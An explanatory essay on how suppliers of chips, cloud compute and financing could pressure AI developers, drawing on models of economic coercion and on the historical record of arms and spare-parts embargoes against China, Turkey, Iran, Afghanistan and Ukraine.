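# How suppliers of computing power can pressure AI developers through access, servicing and financing

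## Who supplies AI developers, and when a threat to stop supplying works

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Training a model and running it for customers takes a lot of computing power, or compute, from thousands of specialised chips working in parallel in data centres. Some developers, Google above all, run their own data centres and design their own chips. Most buy or rent what they need from a few companies, which depend on a few others further up the supply chain. Some of these suppliers also invest in the developers they serve.

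Supplier leverage is a supplier's ability to change a customer's decisions by threatening to withhold, delay or reprice what the customer needs. A company that sells or rents out compute might try to use it to make an AI developer accept a higher price, sign an exclusive contract, give the supplier a say in which customers the developer serves, or change how it trains and releases its models. Supplying something essential is not enough to give a supplier this leverage. For example, a bakery cannot work without electricity, but the power company has no say in what the bakery makes.

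### From chipmaking machines to models

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, provides a useful map of the supply chain in *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, which it prepared for competition authorities. The companies that led each stage in that survey still lead in 2026. The percentages are estimates from 2024 and 2025 and will have changed somewhat since.

The supply chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The latest generations of chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Its two main rivals, Nikon and Canon of Japan, have no working equivalent, so every manufacturer of AI chips uses ASML's equipment.

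Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design. In 2024 it held over 60% of the world's contract chipmaking and about 90% of the contracts for the most advanced chips. Its leadership has said that 99% of AI chips rely on its technology. Samsung is a distant second. Intel has begun large-scale production of advanced chips in the United States after a $32 billion investment, but a leading-edge factory takes years to build. AI chips also need fast memory to supply them with data. SK Hynix of South Korea has more than half of the market for the most important type, high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung and Micron are the other large producers.

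Nvidia designs AI chips and has other companies manufacture them. It has over 80% of the market for the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI work. It keeps that share partly because programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming environment, and moving their work to another company's chips takes time and effort. Reserving factory capacity in advance also helps Nvidia keep its share. AMD is the most direct rival and has signed a large deal to supply OpenAI. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips, but customers can mostly use them only by renting them in the designer's own cloud.

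Cloud providers own data centres and rent out their computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have over 60% of the world market. Oracle is smaller but signed a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI. A group of newer companies, including CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda, rents out almost only AI compute. Developers are at the end of the supply chain and use different mixes of these suppliers.

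Supply is less concentrated at the stages closer to the AI developer. ASML is the only supplier at its stage, and TSMC nearly is at its own. Nvidia has most of the market at its stage, while the three largest cloud providers together have 60% of theirs. AI developers therefore mostly do not buy from the companies with the most control over their stage. If ASML wanted something from Anthropic, it would have to work through TSMC, then a chip designer, then a cloud provider, each with its own interests. Only chip designers and cloud providers can threaten a developer directly.

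### What a supplier can withdraw

A supplier of computing power can cut off an AI developer's access, servicing or financing, and each loss takes a different amount of time to affect the developer.

Access is the ability to buy chips or to use rented ones. Cutting off rented compute works almost immediately, because whatever runs in the provider's data centre stops when the provider closes the account. Refusing to sell new chips works far more slowly, because the developer's existing chips keep running while it falls behind competitors who get the next generation. Nvidia used to release a new generation every two to four years and has now committed to one a year, so a buyer that misses a year of deliveries ends up roughly a generation behind. A cut-off further up the supply chain takes even longer to affect developers. If ASML stopped shipping machines, TSMC would keep making chips with the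 machines it has, and developers might notice only when the new factories they were counting on failed to open.

Servicing means providing the spare parts, repairs, technicians, software updates and licences that keep delivered equipment working. When a maker withdraws support, its equipment degrades over weeks or months as components fail and nobody replaces them. The owner can slow this decline by taking parts from some machines to keep others running. A software licence, however, can lapse on a fixed date.

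Losing financing, whether money or credit, hurts a developer when the next payment it cannot make alone comes due. A developer with two years of cash can ignore a lender's threat for a while, but one that has promised to pay for data centres before they bring in revenue cannot.

The faster a cut-off takes effect, the less time the customer has to find a replacement. A slow cut-off that would eventually do enormous damage may therefore give a supplier less leverage than a fast one that does moderate damage, if the delay lets the customer switch suppliers.

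### Two conditions for a threat to work

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) models how governments coerce other countries and foreign companies, but the logic also applies when one company pressures another. The paper defines power as the ability to get somebody to take an action that is costly to them and that they would otherwise refuse. The target compares bearing the cost of complying and keeping the relationship with avoiding that cost and getting by without the supplier. It complies only if doing so leaves it better off than refusing.

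A customer yields when it would lose more from being cut off than from conceding. This limits what the supplier can demand. If losing the supplier would cost the customer $4 billion, the supplier can extract concessions worth just under $4 billion, and the customer will refuse a request for more. The supplier can raise this limit with a threat that makes refusal worse or a promise that makes compliance better, such as a discount or an early place in the queue for new chips.

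This assumes that the customer believes the threat. Suppose a cloud provider demands that a developer drop a product worth $1 billion to the developer, and that losing the provider's data centres would cost the developer $4 billion. The developer gives in if it is certain that refusing would get it cut off. If it suspects a bluff, it should give in only if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above one in four, because a one-in-four chance of losing $4 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion.

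A supplier's threat to cut off a customer is credible only if the supplier would gain more than it lost by carrying it out. It would lose that customer's money, and in a single encounter it may well gain nothing, since the customer has already refused and punishing it brings in no revenue. Clayton and colleagues argue that repeated dealings can solve this problem. A supplier that deals with many customers over many years may accept a loss today so that the others take its next threat seriously. The gain from a reputation for firmness can outweigh a good deal of lost rent.

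A reputation for firmness can also hurt the supplier, because customers who see it cut someone off learn that depending on it is dangerous. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) show in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that a dominant power can gain by committing to coerce less, because its partners then have less reason to build alternatives. A chip company or cloud provider that wants to keep its customers has the same reason for restraint.

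The state of the market affects both conditions. A shortage makes the developer's loss larger, because it has nowhere else to go, and the supplier's loss smaller. Suppose the developer pays the cloud provider in the earlier example $3 billion a year. In a slack market, the provider would lose most of that sum by closing the account. If other customers were waiting for the same chips, it might replace the developer within weeks and lose perhaps a tenth. The OECD describes demand in the AI compute chain as often outstripping supply, but a building boom could end a shortage and make the same threat less credible.

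Clayton and colleagues' model fits the AI industry badly in two ways. First, it treats each target as one of a vast number of tiny firms, so excluding one does not hurt the coercing power and the threat to do so is automatically credible. But AI developers are few and some are very large. Losing a customer with a $300 billion contract would hurt Oracle. Second, *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, places this kind of power in relationships where nobody can write or enforce complete contracts, as between governments. A developer and its cloud provider have a contract that courts will usually enforce. A supplier that stops performing without a legal ground owes damages, which makes the threat more expensive to carry out. Its leverage should be greatest when the contract does not cover what the developer needs, such as a renewal or more capacity.

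### Hirschman and the advantage of near-total control

The idea that trade creates power goes back at least to *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) by Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi-occupied Europe. Hirschman studied 1930s Germany, which had made itself the main customer and supplier of the farming countries of south-eastern Europe. Because Germany spread its own purchases among several of them, each country needed Germany far more than Germany needed it. Hirschman accepted that both sides gained from the trade but did not think this made it harmless, because the side that gains more also has more to lose when the trade stops. Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian, highlights Hirschman's "influence effect", by which a dominant state arranges its trade so that a disruption hurts its partners.

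Hirschman thought a small country's basic defence was to avoid doing too much of its trade with any single great power. He then devised an index to measure how concentrated a country's trade is among its partners. Competition authorities now use the index to measure market concentration. Economists kept the index but for decades largely ignored the theory, which political scientists took up instead.

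An index of concentration does not measure how easily a buyer can switch suppliers. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, by Clayton and colleagues, takes this into account. In their model, governments first shape their own economies, for example by subsidising a domestic alternative. Then, before production takes place, a dominant country makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer to comply or lose access to everything that country controls. The harm from refusing depends on how much of the firm's spending goes to the dominant country and on how good the substitutes are.

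The most useful result for thinking about AI suppliers is that a supplier's power rises disproportionately as it nears full control of an input. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a plainer account for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, explains that a target facing 95% control has almost no alternative, while one facing 85% control has enough of an alternative to hold out. In their example, the United States and its allies supply 80% to 90% or more of the financial services that many countries import. Financial services are a small part of most countries' spending, but near-total control makes up for that, which would help explain why the United States uses financial sanctions so often. Russia began building its own payment system after 2014, and the three economists think this partly explains why the 2022 sanctions hurt less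 than many expected.

Suppliers can make a stronger threat jointly than separately. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* considers a buyer that can take delivery and then refuse to pay. A buyer that cheats one supplier loses only that supplier if each reacts alone, but loses all of them if they act together or if one power controls them. China's Belt and Road programme bundles loans, construction and manufactured goods in this way, so a government that defaults on the loan risks losing the rest.

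The bundle also benefits the borrower, because a lender that can punish default more severely can safely lend more, and some of these loans might not exist without it. The AI industry has bundles too. Amazon rents data centres to Anthropic, designs chips for it to train on, and invested a further $4 billion in the company in November 2024, when Anthropic named Amazon's cloud its primary training partner. A supplier that is also an investor can threaten more than it could in either role alone, but a cut-off would reduce the value of its shares in the developer.

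### What a cut-off costs

A standard formula gives a sense of the sizes involved. Economists often describe a buyer's choice among similar products with a single number, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily the buyer can replace one supplier's product with another's. Higher means easier. If a supplier with a share s of the buyer's spending disappears, the cost of the input as a whole goes up by a factor of

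(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)), for σ greater than 1.

In this model, each supplier contributes one term to a sum, and the buyer's cost per unit of the input is that sum raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). A supplier's fraction of the sum equals its share of the buyer's spending, s. When the supplier leaves, the sum shrinks to (1 − s) times its former size, so the cost is multiplied by (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ)), which is the same expression written differently.

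For a developer with σ = 3, losing a supplier that accounts for a quarter of its compute spending raises the cost of compute by about 15%. The increase is 41% if the supplier accounts for half of that spending, and 216% if it accounts for nine tenths. The table also includes two elasticities that Clayton and colleagues use for international trade: 6 for goods and most services, and 1.78 for financial services, where substitutes are poor.

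| Lost supplier's share of spending | Cost increase, σ = 6 | Cost increase, σ = 3 | Cost increase, σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 15% | 45% |
| 50% | 15% | 41% | 143% |
| 85% | 46% | 158% | about 1,040% |
| 90% | 58% | 216% | about 1,800% |
| 95% | 82% | 347% | about 4,600% |

The middle column shows the advantage of near-total control. Going from 85% to 95% market share adds 189 percentage points to the cost increase, compared with about 7 for going from 15% to 25%. The rows show that substitutability matters at least as much as market share. A supplier with half of a hard-to-replace input can do more damage than one with 95% of an easily replaced input. As σ falls towards 1, even a tiny supplier becomes indispensable, because nothing else can replace what it supplies.

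The formula also shows why suppliers gain by acting together. If two suppliers each provide 45% of a developer's supply, the departure of either one alone raises the developer's costs by 35%. If both leave at once, the developer loses 90% of its supply and its costs rise by 216%, about three times the sum of the two separate effects.

Nobody knows the value of σ for compute, and 3 is only an illustration. Clayton and colleagues call even the ordinary trade elasticity notoriously hard to estimate. For AI, σ probably depends on the task and the date. Between Nvidia's and Google's chips, it is high for a developer whose software already runs on both and low for one that has written everything for CUDA, at least until its engineers finish rewriting the code. The percentages refer to the cost of compute alone. If compute makes up 60% of a developer's expenses, a 41% increase in its cost adds about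 25% to the total bill.

### When nobody has capacity to spare

The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers keep their prices unchanged and sell as much as the buyer wants, so it understates the harm a cut-off would do in a shortage. Clayton and colleagues say they focus on medium-run effects, when the buyer has had time to rearrange its purchases, and leave aside very short-run disruption.

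By the same mathematics, with σ = 3, a developer that loses half of its supply must buy 2.8 times as much as before from its remaining suppliers to maintain its output. If it loses 90%, it must buy about 32 times as much. A small customer of a large alternative supplier might manage that, but a leading AI developer could not, at least within a year or two, because the rival chip designer would need factory space and memory that other buyers have already booked.

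If the remaining suppliers cannot deliver anything extra, the developer will have less compute, whatever it is willing to pay. A developer that loses half of its supply would keep half of its computing power if the chips were perfect substitutes. With σ = 3, it would keep the equivalent of only 35%, because the remaining chips are a poor fit for some of the work that the lost ones did. In practice, the developer would also bid against other customers for the available supply, which would raise prices for everyone.

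Clayton and colleagues argue that an alternative provider with a 10% market share is enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure, but this protection depends on being small relative to the alternative. A start-up that rents a few hundred chips can quickly move to a minor cloud provider, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic would need far more capacity, and a second supplier protects them only as far as it has capacity to offer. The largest developers may therefore be more exposed than market shares suggest, although losing them would also hurt a supplier most.

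### Who has more to lose

*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) first models a shortage in which prices stay fixed and no supplier can sell more than it did before trade was cut. A buyer that loses one source turns to its others in proportion to what it already bought from each, and 30% of the lost trade is not replaced. Producers that run short of one input cannot simply use more of another, so shortages spread to their customers. The model covers 80 economies and 50 industries. For each of the 3,160 pairs of economies in turn, Bhattathiripad and Veetil cut trade between the two and compare what each loses as a share of its own economic activity.

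Clayton and colleagues measure how much the target would lose, while Bhattathiripad and Veetil call a country powerful if it can hurt another more than it hurts itself. The second measure includes the coercer's own loss, which affects whether a threat is credible.

On that measure, dependence is very lopsided. In the median pair, one side loses 4.4 times as much as the other, relative to the size of its economy, and only about one pair in seven is close to balanced. Cutting trade between the United States and Canada would reduce economic activity by 9.3% in Canada and 1.0% in the United States. Cutting trade between the United States and Mexico would reduce it by 10.9% in Mexico and 0.6% in the United States. The size of these losses depends on assumptions such as the 30%, but at least 99% of pairs kept the same stronger side when the assumptions changed.

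Most of the imbalance comes from size. A lost dollar is a smaller share of a bigger economy, and the bigger economy is the stronger side in 94% of pairs. What the two sides sell each other matters more when they are of similar size. When the larger economy is no more than twice the size of the smaller, the smaller one is the stronger side in 23% of pairs. South Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, but its industry cannot run without the fuel and ores it buys from Australia. Each dollar of those purchases lost reduces economic activity by about $4.60 in Korea and about $1.70 in Australia. A seller of AI chips may likewise be the stronger side against a larger company if the buyer's whole business stops without the chips.

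Governments that use trade restrictions to coerce others are usually stronger than their targets. Bhattathiripad and Veetil collected 45 decisions by governments to restrict trade between 1998 and 2022. The side that started the dispute was stronger in 32 of 36 cases, and in the median case the target bore 94% of the combined loss. In a larger database of sanctions, the side that started it was stronger in 170 of 185 cases. The United States and China appear often in both records and are stronger than nearly every other country, which partly explains the result. But with both excluded from the larger database, the side that started it was still stronger in 94 of 109 cases.

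There is good evidence that coercers tend to target those who have more to lose. But these counts don't show how often coercion works, because they cover the restrictions that governments imposed and not the concessions that followed. They also miss the most successful threats, since a target that gives in at once is never sanctioned and the threat doesn't appear in trade records. Attempts to judge supplier leverage in AI from public disputes have the same gap. Clayton and colleagues have tried to narrow it by using language models to search companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports for threats that executives mention but nobody has carried out.

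Retaliation, by contrast, came from the stronger side in only 3 of the 9 cases in the smaller record, as one would expect, since the retaliating countries had not started the disputes. A few governments also started disputes when they were clearly the weaker side, as India did against China in 2020 and Pakistan did against India in 2019, both after a political or territorial shock. They accepted the larger economic loss because they cared more about something else. A supplier whose owners or government want something other than revenue could likewise act against an AI developer despite losing more, and comparing the two companies' losses would not predict this.

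## Withdrawing spare parts and technicians: the military record

Military aircraft provide the longest record of what happens when a supplier withdraws servicing. A government that owns a fighter jet may still need the manufacturer to keep it flying, and suppliers have used this dependence to pressure customers for decades. A cut-off can ground much of a fleet without changing the policy the supplier objected to, so equipment failures alone are not evidence that the pressure worked.

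### Why aircraft decay without their maker

Aircraft parts wear out at different rates. Mechanics must replace some, such as the turbine discs in a jet engine, after a set amount of use even if they look sound, because a disc that breaks in the air can destroy the aircraft. Other parts stay in place until an inspection finds a crack or a leak. One missing part can ground an otherwise working aircraft, so an air force with nearly all the parts it needs may still have many aircraft that cannot fly.

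Maintenance tasks also differ in difficulty. Ground crews refuel and inspect aircraft between flights, squadron mechanics replace parts, and depots, sometimes in the maker's country, take apart and rebuild engines and airframes. SIGAR's *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), an audit by the US government's Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, found that more than ten years after the United States began rebuilding that air force, US advisers trusted Afghan mechanics to work alone only when preparing some types of aircraft for flight and recovering them after landing.

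Maintaining military equipment can take a lot of labour. The American F-14 fighter needed 50 hours of maintenance for every hour in the air, according to *Clipped Wings?* (Salisbury, 2023), a King's College London study of arms embargoes. At that rate, an F-14 that flew 20 hours a month would have kept about six mechanics busy full time.

Aircraft also depend on information, including repair manuals, diagnostic software and files that help their defences recognise enemy radars. Armed forces can even depend on outsiders for a list of their own spare parts. Former Afghan officials told the inspector general's office that American-funded contractors controlled the computer system that tracked their forces' supplies, because the US government feared corruption. After the contractors left in 2021, Afghan staff had almost no way to look up what was in their own warehouses.

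Jenkins (2019) explains in *Arming Strategies and State Behavior* that an arms sale gives the seller lasting power because the original seller is usually best placed to provide parts, munitions and upgrades. The relationship can last decades, and the seller can withhold support whenever the two governments fall out. A buyer can protect itself by purchasing from several countries, but then its equipment works together less well and each type needs its own mechanics and supplies. Jenkins found that countries with reason to fear an attack were more likely to accept these drawbacks.

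A supplier that makes only one component can have the same power. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia. Britain wanted to keep selling the kingdom Eurofighter jets, but the jets contained German parts. *Defense offsets and political leverage* (Spindel, 2024) reports that Britain could not complete the sales.

### Five withdrawals

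| Case | What the supplier withdrew | How long it took or lasted | What the customer used instead | Did its policy change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1960 | Soviet experts and technical cooperation | Experts gone in about six weeks | Its own engineers | No |
| Turkey, 1975–78 | US arms and parts | Over three years | Other NATO suppliers, domestic industry | Not on Cyprus |
| Iran, from 1979 | US parts and technicians | Severe shortages within a year or so | Stockpiles, old aircraft, smuggling | No |
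| Afghanistan, 2021 | US-funded mechanics | Black Hawk readiness halved in about a month | Advice by video | The US made no demand |
| Ukraine, March 2025 | US arms and intelligence | Eight days | Existing stocks, some European help | Yes, to a limited extent |

In the 1950s, the Soviet Union helped China build factories and aircraft and start a nuclear programme. In July 1960, during a quarrel over ideology and foreign policy, Moscow announced that it was recalling all its experts, and they left between late July and early September. In a February 1964 letter to Moscow, the Chinese Communist Party said the Soviet Union had withdrawn 1,390 experts, cancelled 343 contracts and abandoned 257 scientific and technical projects. These figures come from one side of the quarrel. The economic damage is hard to isolate because China was already in the famine that followed its Great Leap Forward.

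Chinese engineers kept working with what the Soviets had left behind. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964, four years and three months after the withdrawal was announced. Combat aircraft took longer, and Salisbury dates China's ability to develop its own jets to the 1970s. The withdrawal therefore delayed some programmes by years, but Beijing did not return to the Soviet line, and the two countries fought on their border in 1969.

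Turkey invaded Cyprus in July 1974 using American weapons, and the US Congress stopped arms supplies to Turkey in February 1975. *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes a severe shortage of military supplies in Turkey. Congress relaxed the embargo later that year and ended it in 1978.

Turkey kept its troops on Cyprus despite the American arms embargo. Eight days after the embargo began, Turkish Cypriot leaders declared a separate state within a proposed federation, and that summer Turkey suspended most American operations at bases on its territory. The embargo also gave Turkey a lasting reason to depend less on the United States. Turkey bought arms from other NATO countries and invested in its own arms industry, which kept growing after the embargo ended. According to Stimson, the share of equipment that Turkey obtains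 abroad has since fallen from 70% to 30%.

**Iran.** Under the Shah, Iran bought American F-4, F-5 and F-14 fighters, and about 800 engineers from Grumman, the F-14's maker, worked in the country. They left around the time of the 1979 revolution, and the United States imposed an embargo. Salisbury reports that by May 1980 the CIA had found that Iran had taken many of its F-14s apart for spares. According to a 1984 assessment, 150 fighters could not fly and Iran had nearly used up the parts in them. By then Iran had been at war with Iraq for almost four years, so combat and heavy use account for some of the decline.

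Iran had an unusual advantage because the Shah's government had ordered huge stocks of parts. Records of them were poor, and an American official said in 1989 that the Iranians were still finding full warehouses. Iran reportedly hired 120 engineers from countries including South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines, and obtained F-4 parts from Israel. It also bought from smugglers inside the US Navy, who ordered about $25 million of surplus F-14 parts through three aircraft carriers. Four decades after the revolution, the US Defense Intelligence Agency still rated the Shah's American aircraft as the most capable in Iran's air force.

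The US arms embargo left Iran with far fewer working aircraft but did not persuade its government to change its policies. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly broke the embargo and sold Iran missiles and spare parts, hoping Tehran would get American hostages in Lebanon released. The kidnappers freed three hostages, but militants in Lebanon seized three more.

**Afghanistan.** The United States had built the Afghan air force and set aside $705 million in fiscal year 2020 for contractors to maintain it. Afghan mechanics did 95% of the work on their Russian-designed Mi-17 helicopters, which they had known for years. The United States was replacing these with American Black Hawks, on which contractors did all the work. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) reports that this change delayed the air force's self-sufficiency until at least 2030.

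The February 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban required contractors to leave along with the troops. American advisers judged that without the contractors, no Afghan aircraft type could stay effective in combat for more than a few months. Task & Purpose, a military news site, quoted this warning from the inspector general before the withdrawal.

The share of Afghan military aircraft ready to fly fell quickly after the United States withdrew on-site maintenance in May 2021. At the end of March, up to 143 of the 162 aircraft were fit for missions, Task & Purpose reported. *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021) cites the inspector general's figures showing that the share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77% in April and May to 39% in June, and the share of AC-208 light attack planes fell from 93% to 63%. With the 33 Black Hawks that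 Afghanistan had in June, this would mean a drop from about 25 working helicopters to 13. The official count of "usable" aircraft was still 167 on 30 June, according to Defense Daily's *Demilitarization of 73 Aircraft in Kabul May Have Involved 8 Types*, so a count of airframes would not have shown the decline.

Once abroad, contractors could advise Afghan mechanics only by video and similar links. Aircraft stopped flying partly because the contractors had left and partly because Afghan crews were flying more missions to hold back the advancing Taliban. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog* quotes the inspector general as attributing lower readiness in five of the seven aircraft types to both causes. The government's collapse in August also had causes other than grounded aircraft. American airstrikes had fallen from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, many soldiers had gone unpaid for months,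 and President Ashraf Ghani kept replacing commanders.

The contractors' departure shows how fast capability can fall but reveals little about coercion, because Washington was not using it to obtain anything from Kabul. A smaller episode reveals more. Between August and November 2018 the American command withheld $582,306 from the Afghan defence ministry because officials kept sending special operations aircraft on routine support jobs. Misuse still accounted for 48% of those aircraft's flights in January and February 2020, and 33% in April and May. The unit often broke American rules even though it depended heavily on American money and mechanics.

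The United States paused arms deliveries to Ukraine on 3 March 2025, three days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled publicly at the White House. By 5 March it had also stopped sharing much of its intelligence. Ukraine still had ammunition, so the arms pause alone would have taken weeks or months to do serious harm. Losing intelligence was more urgent because Ukraine could not stockpile it, and a warning of a missile launch is useless an hour later. France said it was sharing its own intelligence, but Europe could not quickly replace American satellites. During the pause, Russian troops recaptured much of the land Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, but they had already been advancing there, so the effect of the pause is hard to measure.

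On 4 March Zelensky called the White House meeting regrettable and said he was ready to work under Trump's leadership. On 11 March Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed arms deliveries and intelligence sharing. This is the only case of the five in which the customer moved towards the supplier's position soon after a cut-off. The concession was modest, because Ukraine had itself proposed a partial truce on 4 March, the ceasefire would take effect only if Russia also agreed, and Ukraine did not give up its claim to occupied territory.

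The different outcomes fit the bargaining condition that a customer yields only if being cut off would hurt it more than conceding. Congress wanted Turkey to give up the gains of a war it had just won, whereas Washington wanted Ukraine to accept a truce that it could partly support. Ukraine was also fighting for survival and had no time to adapt. One quick success does not establish a rule, but it suggests that a supplier is more likely to get its way if it cuts a customer off suddenly and demands little than if it demands a lot while the customer's equipment slowly decays.

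### How air forces keep flying

Salisbury describes two strategies for responding to an embargo, and most air forces use some of both. An air force can keep relying on foreign supplies and look for new ways to get them, or it can try to make what it needs at home.

The easiest way to cope with a parts cutoff is to draw on a stockpile, which Iran had built up largely by accident. The next is cannibalisation, or stripping some aircraft to repair others, which all air forces do occasionally. This keeps the remaining aircraft flying for longer, but the part that grounded the first aircraft is often the one that the others will need next, and each stripped aircraft has only one or two of them.

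An air force can also look for new suppliers and technicians. When Britain stopped selling spares to South Africa in 1963, South Africa turned to France. France stopped selling it aircraft in the late 1970s but kept honouring its contracts for parts. Foreigners reportedly made up about a tenth of the 6,100 workers at South Africa's largest aerospace company in the late 1980s. Rhodesia, the white-minority state that is now Zimbabwe, relied on South African firms for difficult repairs.

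Governments that cannot find a willing seller turn to the black market, where prices are high and quality is uncertain. American prosecutors charged five people in 1987 over a network that had sent South Africa 79 shipments of aircraft parts, worth $2.4 million, in seven years. Rhodesia smuggled in whole aircraft, including as many as 20 light Cessnas, which were adequate only because Rhodesia was fighting guerrillas who had no air force rather than a country with modern fighters.

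Domestic industry offers more independence but takes longer to build. By 1979 South Africa could reportedly make every spare part for its French helicopters. In the 1980s it rebuilt its French Mirage jets into a new model, the Cheetah, with Israeli help. It later claimed it could make jet engines but still had to import the titanium.

Even Russia, which designs its own combat aircraft, depends on foreign parts. A 2017 Russian report on helicopter jamming equipment found that domestic manufacturers could replicate only 242 of the 921 foreign components the equipment needed. After the 2022 sanctions, Russian airlines began stripping Western-built airliners for spares.

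Salisbury notes that no embargo has ever blocked all supplies. But an aircraft that can still take off may be of limited military use. Commanders who cannot replace losses avoid risks, and pilots get less practice. North Korea, which is short of fuel as well as parts, gives its pilots only 15 to 25 flying hours a year. An embargo can weaken an air force for decades without changing the government's policies.

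### How often suppliers get their way

Sislin (1994) made the most systematic count, collecting 191 cases between 1950 and 1992 in which the United States tried to use arms supplies to make recipients comply with its wishes. He tested 16 factors that might explain success, including features of the demand, the recipient and world politics. Promises and rewards were more likely to work than other approaches.

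The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours selling fewer arms, reports that Sislin classed 80 of the attempts, or 42%, as successes. It objects that 30 of these were really purchases, in which the United States exchanged arms for military bases, raw materials or further arms orders. Excluding these, it puts the success rate at 31%.

That calculation removes the 30 successful purchases from both the successes and the total, which leaves 50 out of 161, or 31%. It doesn't remove failed attempts at such purchases, so if the sample contains any, 31% is too low for the remaining attempts. The 42% figure is probably too high for threats to cut off supplies, because Sislin's sample also includes promises, which worked better. Neither figure adjusts for how much the United States asked for, and a vote at the United Nations is easier to give than a withdrawal from conquered land.

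Even votes can be hard to influence with aid. The Reagan administration began monitoring how aid recipients voted at the United Nations in 1986, and in about 20 cases over the next two years it cut aid to governments it thought insufficiently supportive. An analysis that Cato cites found no link between changes in American support and changes in voting.

Dependence can also give the customer influence over the supplier. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that once a supplier has trained an army and built its own plans around that army's success, it has reason to keep supplying weapons. *Arms for influence?* goes further, using cases of American arms sales to argue that the sales gave Washington no leverage and instead gave its junior partners opportunities to influence it.

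### Whether buyers go elsewhere

American officials often hesitate to suspend arms sales because they expect the buyer to turn to Russia or China. Raymond Rounds made this case in 2019 against an embargo on Saudi Arabia, which he said would damage relations without changing Saudi conduct. Miller (2026), in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, argues that this fear weakens the United States because it makes a partner's threat to leave believable. He reads the research as showing that military aid tends to influence partners most effectively when it has conditions attached.

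Stimson answers the fear that buyers will switch suppliers by arguing that switching is slow and expensive. A new fighter needs new spare parts, training and workshops, and may not communicate with the radars and missiles the country already owns. The old supplier may also stop supporting the aircraft the buyer still needs during the change. A country that received its weapons through American grants would also have to find the money for new ones.

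Pakistan's experience supports both sides. The United States has repeatedly suspended aid to it, and China has been its largest supplier since the 1960s, providing over 40% of its arms imports. But for most of that time Chinese weapons were less advanced than American ones, and Pakistan bought almost nothing from the Soviet Union. It has made narrow concessions to keep its American F-16 fighters supplied. Turkey's experience is also mixed. After it bought a Russian air defence system in 2019, the United States expelled it from the F-35 fighter programme. Turkey then refrained from activating the Russian system and pressed the United States to sell it more F-16s, for which it had already built factories and workshops.

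The two positions mostly concern different periods. A cut-off does damage at first because a buyer cannot replace a fleet within a year, but over ten or twenty years the buyer can spread its purchases among several suppliers and develop its own industry. The difficulty of switching also explains why a buyer loses capability better than it explains why a buyer would obey its supplier. Stimson itself finds it hard to say what influence the United States has gained from Turkey's dependence, given how often Turkey has acted against American wishes in Syria and within NATO.

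*The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, proposes a theory of how customers respond when a supplier cuts off arms. In this theory, the response depends on whether the customer has another source for the weapons it needs and whether it believes the supplier cares about its security. A customer with no alternative can give in or endure the shortage. One with an alternative can use it to bargain for better treatment or can switch suppliers. The dissertation reports that cut-offs of Iraq between 1958 and 1982 and Pakistan between 1947 and 1981 fit this pattern. If the theory is right, a cut-off that convinces a customer its supplier is unreliable may change how it responds to the next one.

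### The threats that leave no record

A list of embargoes, like Bhattathiripad and Veetil's count of trade disputes, leaves out the threats that worked at once, which can badly distort the success rate. Suppose suppliers threaten 100 customers. Sixty give in at once, the other 40 refuse and lose their supplies, and eight of those later give in too. Someone who studied only the embargoes would find a success rate of 20%, although 68 of the 100 threats worked. The customers on the list are also the most determined, since they refused despite knowing what might follow. Turkey in 1975 is a good example.

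In *The Case for Arms Embargoes Against Uncooperative Partners*, Miller and Binder (2019) point to several successes from brief suspensions or threats. In 2005 the United States suspended a joint weapons project with Israel and persuaded it to cancel a sale of drone equipment to China. Later, in return for the release of $195 million in suspended aid, Egypt promised to resolve a criminal case against 41 foreign NGO workers and to suspend military cooperation with North Korea. These demands were much smaller than those behind the best-known embargoes.

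Some apparent failures may also reflect weak pressure. After Egypt's military coup in 2013, the United States suspended part of its aid, and the generals stayed in power. But Miller and Binder point out that American officials soon told the Egyptian government that the aid would return, and that maintenance continued throughout. Egypt's aircraft could keep flying, so the suspension does not show what withdrawing servicing would have achieved.

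Other errors push the estimate up. Suppliers are less likely to make a threat they expect to fail, so the threats they do make work more often than an average threat would. People who favour using leverage may also credit it with concessions the customer would have made anyway. Miller and Binder cite the 2018 agreement over the Yemeni port of Hodeidah as a partial success for American pressure on Saudi Arabia, but the parties also faced other pressures.

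Sislin's sample partly avoids the problem because it includes attempts at influence that never became embargoes, but it can include only attempts that somebody recorded. Some customers also avoid disputes by anticipating their supplier's objections. After American pressure halted Israeli arms exports to China, an Israeli official quoted by Cato said that Israel would have no choice but to comply if Washington also objected to sales to other countries. A customer that expects to comply may never propose such a sale, leaving no threat or refusal to count.

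## Maintaining AI chips: failures, spare parts, software and remote control

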